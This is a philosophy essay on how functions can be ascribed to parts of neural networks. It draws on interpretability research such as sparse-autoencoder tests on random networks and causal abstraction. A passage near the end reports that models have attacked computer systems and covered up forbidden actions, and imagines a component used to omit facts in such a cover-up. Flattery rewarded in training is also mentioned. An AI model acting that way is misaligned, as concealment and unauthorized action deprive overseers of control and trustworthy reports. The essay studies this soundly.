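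This condition excludes very little. A network with random weights is hierarchical, and so is one that makes mistakes, since the units together produce an output that no unit could produce alone. Davies also requires every part of a system to contribute to its systemic capacities. When the small network makes its error, h₂ is 0 and only h₁ contributes, so making the error is not a capacity of the whole network. But under the same rule, supplying Mary's name is not a capacity of the whole of GPT-2 small if a single head plays no part in it. Davies would have to treat the contributing heads as a system of their own, and one can equally treat h₁, the inputs and the output as a system for making the error.

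A more interesting difficulty is that one unit can serve several purposes at once. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers have known since the 1980s that training tends to produce "shared, distributed, overlapping encodings". Unlike a muscle cell in the heart, which belongs to no other organ, a unit may help to represent many *features*, the things in the input that a network tracks.

Even the two hidden units do this. Their sum, h₁ + h₂, indicates whether the inputs differ. Their difference, h₁ − h₂, is 1 if x₁ is larger, −1 if x₂ is larger and 0 if they are equal. Call the sum *a* and the difference *b*. Each unit helps to represent both features, and one can also recover the units from the features:

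- h₁ = (a + b) / 2
- h₂ = (a − b) / 2

So one could say that the units make up the features, or the reverse. But parthood goes only one way, so if muscle cells are parts of a heart, the heart is not a part of the muscle cells.

One answer is that the units are more basic because the network applies its rule, replacing negative totals with zero, to each unit separately. Sharing units between features also doesn't by itself eliminate levels. The same person can sit on several committees, and each committee can still do things that none of its members can do alone. Davies could similarly say that the capacity to represent a feature arises from the organised capacities of the units, even if those units also do other things.

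But this answer makes the levels too easy to find. Any other combination of the two units, such as 3h₁ + 7h₂, would also be at a higher level than they are, whether or not the network uses it, so the restriction would exclude almost nothing. Davies could instead require each unit to belong to only one higher-level part. That would exclude such combinations, but it would also exclude many features that networks do use and reject shared units that do have functions. His restriction therefore needs a separate rule for which combinations count as parts.

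### Which combinations count as parts?

Geiger and colleagues offer something close to such a rule. To determine when a network carries out a given algorithm, they limit which *mappings* are allowed, where a mapping matches parts of the network to steps of the algorithm.

The strictest kind of mapping divides the network's units into groups that do not overlap. Each step of the algorithm corresponds to one group, and some units may correspond to no step. Changing a group must always have the same effect as changing its step. Geiger and colleagues call an algorithm that fits this way a *constructive abstraction* of the network. Since no unit belongs to two groups, the groups are parts in much the same sense as organs are.

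Trained networks rarely divide up so neatly. Geiger and other researchers had earlier studied a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike, a task Sutter and colleagues also used. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match and then compares the results. The researchers found no groups of units that fitted these steps, but they did find a fit after they *rotated* the activations of a layer, which means replacing the units with an equal number of weighted sums of them, much as *a* and *b* replace h₁ and h₂.

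Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a *translation* before the grouping. A translation describes the network with new quantities from which one can recover the old ones exactly. They hold that a network carries out an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network.

Without further limits, this is very permissive, as one of their own examples shows. In it, a system for comparing two pairs has only two internal parts. D₁ checks whether the first pair matches. D₂ works out the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Nothing uses D₁, and no part checks the second pair separately. But a new quantity, defined as 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise, always indicates whether the second pair matches. With that translation, the system fits the obvious algorithm perfectly. Sutter and colleagues' proof that any suitable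 algorithm fits a network relies on the same freedom, but uses much more complicated translations.

A natural limit is to allow only linear translations. Geiger and colleagues' reason is that if one can read a piece of information off a layer by a weighted sum, later parts of the network can probably read it easily too. This limit rules out the new quantity in the example, because whether D₁ and D₂ agree is not a weighted sum of the two. But it may be too strict, because some small networks that learned to repeat sequences store the symbols in a way that no linear translation reveals. In 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

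They do not require linearity in general. They are inclined to accept any translation that works when the aim is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour. For predictions about new inputs, they think the parts should be "native to how the system works". For example, someone who has really learned to compare pairs of faces by the obvious algorithm should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Researchers have used linear translations to make similar predictions about language models, such as whether a model that can tell if a price lies between two others can still do so when the currency changes.

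This is a better constraint on parts than anything in Cummins, Craver or Davies. It gives a reason to reject combinations whose apparent role depends on a complicated translation, and it can be tested by experiment. It doesn't always pick out a single set of parts, since h₁ and h₂ are a linear translation of *a* and *b*, and both descriptions predict the small network's output equally well. Linear translations can also mislead, as when Sutter and colleagues seemed to find a carried digit that the model hardly used.

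The constraint also doesn't help us choose which capacity to explain. Suppose a language model regularly makes the same mistake in arithmetic, and someone uses a simple linear translation to find the units responsible. The explanation may perfectly predict the model's wrong answers to new sums.

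## Whether appeals to practice, interests and goals carry over to networks

A researcher who knows which combinations of units count as a network's parts must still choose whether to explain its right answers or its mistakes. In biology, some philosophers let scientists choose what to explain, and others tried to settle the choice by what the organism needs. The first approach is hard to apply to networks because the science that studies them is very new, and the second because a network has no life to preserve.

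### Is there a settled practice?

Amundson and Lauder told critics to judge Cummins's account by what scientists do, since anatomists don't spend their time on silly capacities. This reply works only if scientists broadly agree about which parts to study and which capacities to explain.

Researchers still disagree about what the parts of a network are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that neurons, weights and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. The best-known example is a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated features into the same units, and they built tools to separate them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence. In the last layer of one early image network, almost no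 units were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. If other networks are similar, units may be the natural parts, and many rival divisions will look as arbitrary as dividing the heart into slices.

Agreement about the parts would not settle which capacities to explain. Anatomists typically choose structures that matter in an animal's life, but people who study networks often choose a behaviour because it is unwanted. To explain why a model broke a rule, they describe what its components contributed. They therefore ascribe functions of the kind that an appeal to their practice would have to exclude to meet the liberality objection.

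*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats identifying the functional roles of components as unfinished work, and asks how researchers can avoid imposing human bias on their explanations. An appeal to the field's practice can hardly settle what the functions are while researchers are still working out how to find them.

### Looking for functions in untrained networks

Amundson and Lauder also argued that complex organisation comes from natural selection, which is why clouds don't have it. Training is the obvious counterpart for networks. Because a network's weights are random before training, researchers can examine a system that has all the parts but none of the history, which biologists can't do. If training plays the role that selection plays in the argument, methods for finding functions should succeed on trained networks and fail on untrained ones.

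One popular method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to redescribe the activations in one layer of the first. It has a long list of candidate features, called latents, each with its own pattern of activations. It approximates the layer's activations *x* as

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each *d* is the pattern for one latent and each *z* is how active that latent is. For any given word, nearly all the *z*s are zero, so a few latents describe it. Researchers hope that these latents correspond to features the network uses.

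Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions and a control:

- the model as it was before any training;
- a version with new random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones;
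- a similar version that kept the trained model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that stand for words; and
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of every word, so that no word looked the same twice.

They then took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had another language model write an explanation of each one, based on the passages that activated it. They scored each explanation by having the language model use it to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent.

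In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest, the random versions did noticeably worse. Heap and colleagues also mention two earlier studies with clearer contrasts, one of single-layer transformers and one of models trained on chess games. They suggest that chess may differ because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way most words are.

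A random network may get a good score because its input is already sparse. Any passage contains only a few of the many things people write about. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where *D* contains the patterns and most of the numbers in *z* are zero. Multiplying by random weights *W* gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the patterns, but the same few nonzero numbers in *z* still describe the result. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, and Heap and colleagues found signs that these can make activations even sparser.

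A random network does respond differently to different words, and these latents may correctly describe how it does so. By Cummins's definition, something in the network could have the function of responding to the word "cat", relative to the network's capacity to keep words distinct. It would contribute to that capacity without any history of selection, as the clouds do in their case.

Amundson and Lauder could reply that such an analysis involves hardly any organisation, and there is some evidence for this. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there tracked more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, with many latents responding to only one word or a few. Spread is a rough measure of abstractness, but the difference suggests that training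 produces organisation that random weights lack.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made the autoencoder partly random. In some versions they fixed the patterns at random values or let them move only a limited distance from random starting points. In others they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. The results were close to those of ordinary autoencoders:

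| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well it reconstructs the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well explanations of its latents predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well its latents pick out known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely one can edit the model's behaviour with it | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that a latent can be easy to explain, and even useful for changing the model's behaviour, without being one of the parts the model uses in its computation. It doesn't show that the latents were meaningless, because the rest of each autoencoder was still trainable.

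Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

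*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes routinely comparing trained networks with random ones. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. A researcher studying a trained network would apply the same method to it and to, say, 20 random networks. If the trained network beats all 20, the probability of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21, just below the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

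This comparison would be a good addition to the field's practice and would exclude many idle functions. But trained networks also make systematic mistakes that random networks don't, and the mechanism behind such a mistake would easily pass the comparison. Training can therefore replace selection in Amundson and Lauder's argument, but only as the weaker kind of filter, which excludes clouds but still allows thumping to count as a function of the heart.

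### The function belongs to the question

Perspectivalism needs the least change to work for networks, because it doesn't require the parts to have ancestors or the system to have goals.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view and makes it more exact. Its position is that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose, but that the best explanation becomes an objective matter once researchers specify three things:

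1. the queries they want to answer, such as "what would the output be if this unit were zero?", and how much each one matters;
2. the kinds of explanation they will accept; and
3. how they will measure error.

The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = average of D(a, aₑ) over the queries

where *a* is the true answer to a query, aₑ is the answer that *e* predicts, and *D* measures the difference. The best explanation is the one with the lowest error, and nobody's preferences can change which one that is. This is close to what Weber says about functions in organisms.

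Specifying the queries doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Narrowing the question by removing queries can't rule out any explanation that answered them all perfectly, and it may make others perfect that failed only on the removed queries. Researchers can also choose a task that favours the explanation they already prefer. According to the paper, they need only report the choice.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, causal and "ontic", a philosophers' term for explanations that cite what is really there. They must also be about the network in isolation and explain why it gives the outputs it does. This seems to leave less to interests, because it fixes the containing system, so nobody can give a unit a new function by including the user or the company. But these requirements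 allow explanations of the network's mistakes as well as its right answers, since both are outputs with real causes.

Research priorities in this field can also change quickly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by breaking them down into components and describing how these work together. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may miss problems if they read only what a model writes. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda,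 Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar shift that a team at Google DeepMind had announced a year earlier.

Suppose a component helps a model keep track of what the user already knows. A researcher studying the whole model might say that the component's function is to prevent repetition. An investigator studying a cover-up by the model might find that the same component helped it choose which facts to leave out. On the perspectivalist view, both are right, and the component's function differs between the two inquiries even though the model's weights are the same. If functions depended on the settled concerns of a research community, as Hardcastle proposed, a few laboratories could change them within a year. It is more sensible to tie a component's function to the capacity it contributes to, regardless of who is studying it.

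Even then, the function depends on the investigator's question as well as on the network, so a list of what each component does would be incomplete unless it also gave the question behind each entry. This is acceptable for most research. But the investigator may want to know whether the component is *for* concealment or whether concealment is a side effect of something useful, and the answer could affect how developers retrain the model. Perspectivalism supports only the claim that the component contributes to both.

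### Can the training objective fix the capacity?

A network's developers choose a *training objective*, which is usually to reduce a number called the *loss*. One could say that a part's function is whatever it does to lower the loss. Unlike an organism's goals, the objective is written in the training program, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour.

This works well for the small network with two hidden units. Take the loss to be the average squared error over its four possible inputs:

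| Training task | Loss with h₁ | Loss without h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that exactly one input is 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Detect that x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

h₁ has a function if the objective is the first task, but it only does harm if the objective is the second. Under Cummins's definition, it has a function in both cases.

The objective can also help assign functions to parts that lower the score of the right answer. When a language model is trained to predict text, its loss for each word is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the one the model ranks higher is right 80 per cent of the time. If the model always gives that word a probability of 99 per cent, its average loss is about 0.93. If a part reduces this probability to 80 per cent, the average loss falls to about 0.50. So relative to the objective,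 the part's function is to prevent overconfidence, even though it lowers the score of the right word in most cases.

However, almost anything that improves prediction lowers the loss. People misspell words and get sums wrong, so a model predicts their writing better if it can predict their errors. A part that makes the model write "recieve" in the right places would therefore have that function. The steady signal that Yavuz found would also have a function, because a model needed it to name capitals, even though it seemed to contain nothing about them. The objective settles which capacity to analyse, but that capacity is so broad that it excludes little of what the network learned to do.

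Later training may also change the objective. Developers often first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people rate highly. The part that predicts misspellings lowered the loss in the first stage and is probably a nuisance in the second. If the latest objective determines the part's function, the part loses that function even if its weights stay the same. If the original objective does, the part keeps a function that the developers no longer want it to perform. One could instead choose the objective that explains why the part is there, but this makes functions depend on history.

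### Butlin: training as a source of functions

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts that history matters and extends the selected-effect account from natural selection to learning. Natural selection changes how common traits are in a population, while training changes the weights of a single network, but in both cases whether a feature lasts depends on its effects. When training stabilises a feature because of some effect, producing that effect becomes the feature's function. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Training preserved combinations of weights that made certain patterns of activation lead to the answer "panda", because those patterns tended to occur when the picture showed a panda.

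Butlin knows that persisting because of its effects isn't always enough to give something a function, since the gas leak in Boorse's laboratory does that too. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than offering one general rule. Learning is included because it too can build up complex features over time and enable a system to achieve the same result reliably in varied conditions, while a gas leak does neither.

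This account distinguishes a function from a side effect more clearly than the training objective alone does. Suppose the units that cause a regular mistake in arithmetic also help with many other sums. If training preserved them because they produced correct answers, producing correct answers is their function and the mistake is a side effect, like the thump of the heart. But if human raters had rewarded flattery, flattering people could be a function of whatever produces it, even if the developers didn't want it.

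Amundson and Lauder objected that biologists can rarely find out what selection favoured. A network's history is easier to study, because developers know the objective and can save copies of the weights during training. The Pythia models come with such copies, including the untrained version that Heap and colleagues used. A latent that responds to a single word may have been there from the start, so its presence in a trained network doesn't show that training stabilised it. One would have to compare the copies to check whether training strengthened the latent, and also check how that affected the loss.

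Butlin distinguishes the functions of parts from the *goals* of whole systems, and argues that most training doesn't create goals. AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which each example comes with the correct answer and the network's output has no effect on the next example. In *reinforcement learning*, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next, so it has to learn which actions lead to good situations later.

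A common method, Q-learning, does this by estimating the total future reward, Q(s, a), of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where *R* is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the action earns nothing, so R = 0, but leads to a situation worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate was 4, the result is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up. In this way a system that plays computer games can learn to make a move that scores no points but makes points possible later. Butlin says that such a system has a goal, because it produces outputs for the sake of what they lead to.

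By this standard, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word has no goal, although its parts have functions. We therefore can't choose the capacity to analyse by asking what the model is trying to achieve, as Boorse might. Reinforcement learning from people's ratings may change this. The words a model has already written affect what it writes next, and the raters judge the whole answer, so the training seems to meet Butlin's conditions. The model would keep its goals after developers froze its weights, because its outputs would still result from that training. A second model trained by supervised learning to copy the first would behave the same way but have no goals.

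Butlin's account of functions therefore replaces Cummins's more than it restricts it. If someone typed the weights of a trained network into a new one, the two networks would work identically, but training would have stabilised nothing in the second. Their corresponding parts would have the same functions on Cummins's account, but on Butlin's the second network's parts would have none, unless they inherited them from the copied weights or got them from the intentions of the person who typed them.

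### Parts that nobody would miss

The self-maintenance account barely applies to networks. Unlike a heart, a unit in a trained network does nothing to preserve itself. Its weights are stored in a file and would stay there even if nobody ran the network again. The account therefore gives no unit a function, which makes it far too strict. One could enlarge the system to include the company that runs the model, since a useful model earns money that pays for its computers. But then anything that attracted customers, including flattery, would help the model persist and so count as a function.

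Another way to limit functions is to count only the parts whose removal makes the network perform worse. This fails when parts are redundant, as it does for Cummins's left kidney. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls such cases *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. It recommends more targeted interventions, which change what a part does instead of only removing it. But other parts can compensate for an intervention, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists as unsolved the problem of telling these responses apart from the original causes.

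Removing parts can even make most of a network look dispensable. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters 2026) reports a result from Goodfire in which removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. The models used only some of their blocks of units for each word. A neuron that is weak on one word may be strong on another, so the result doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the neurons are useless. Removing a part that matters only for rare words will also have little effect on the average loss, even if the part is important when those words appear.

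Morrow's condition for ecosystems handles redundancy better, because it depends on whether a part keeps its capacity when circumstances change, not on whether removing the part does harm. A backup attention head meets the corresponding condition if it can still copy a name whatever text the model receives. But the weights stay fixed once training ends, so every unit keeps the same capacities for all inputs. For example, h₁ can always become 1 when only x₁ is 1, whether this produces the right answer or the wrong one. The condition therefore can't exclude errors as it excludes overbrowsing by deer.
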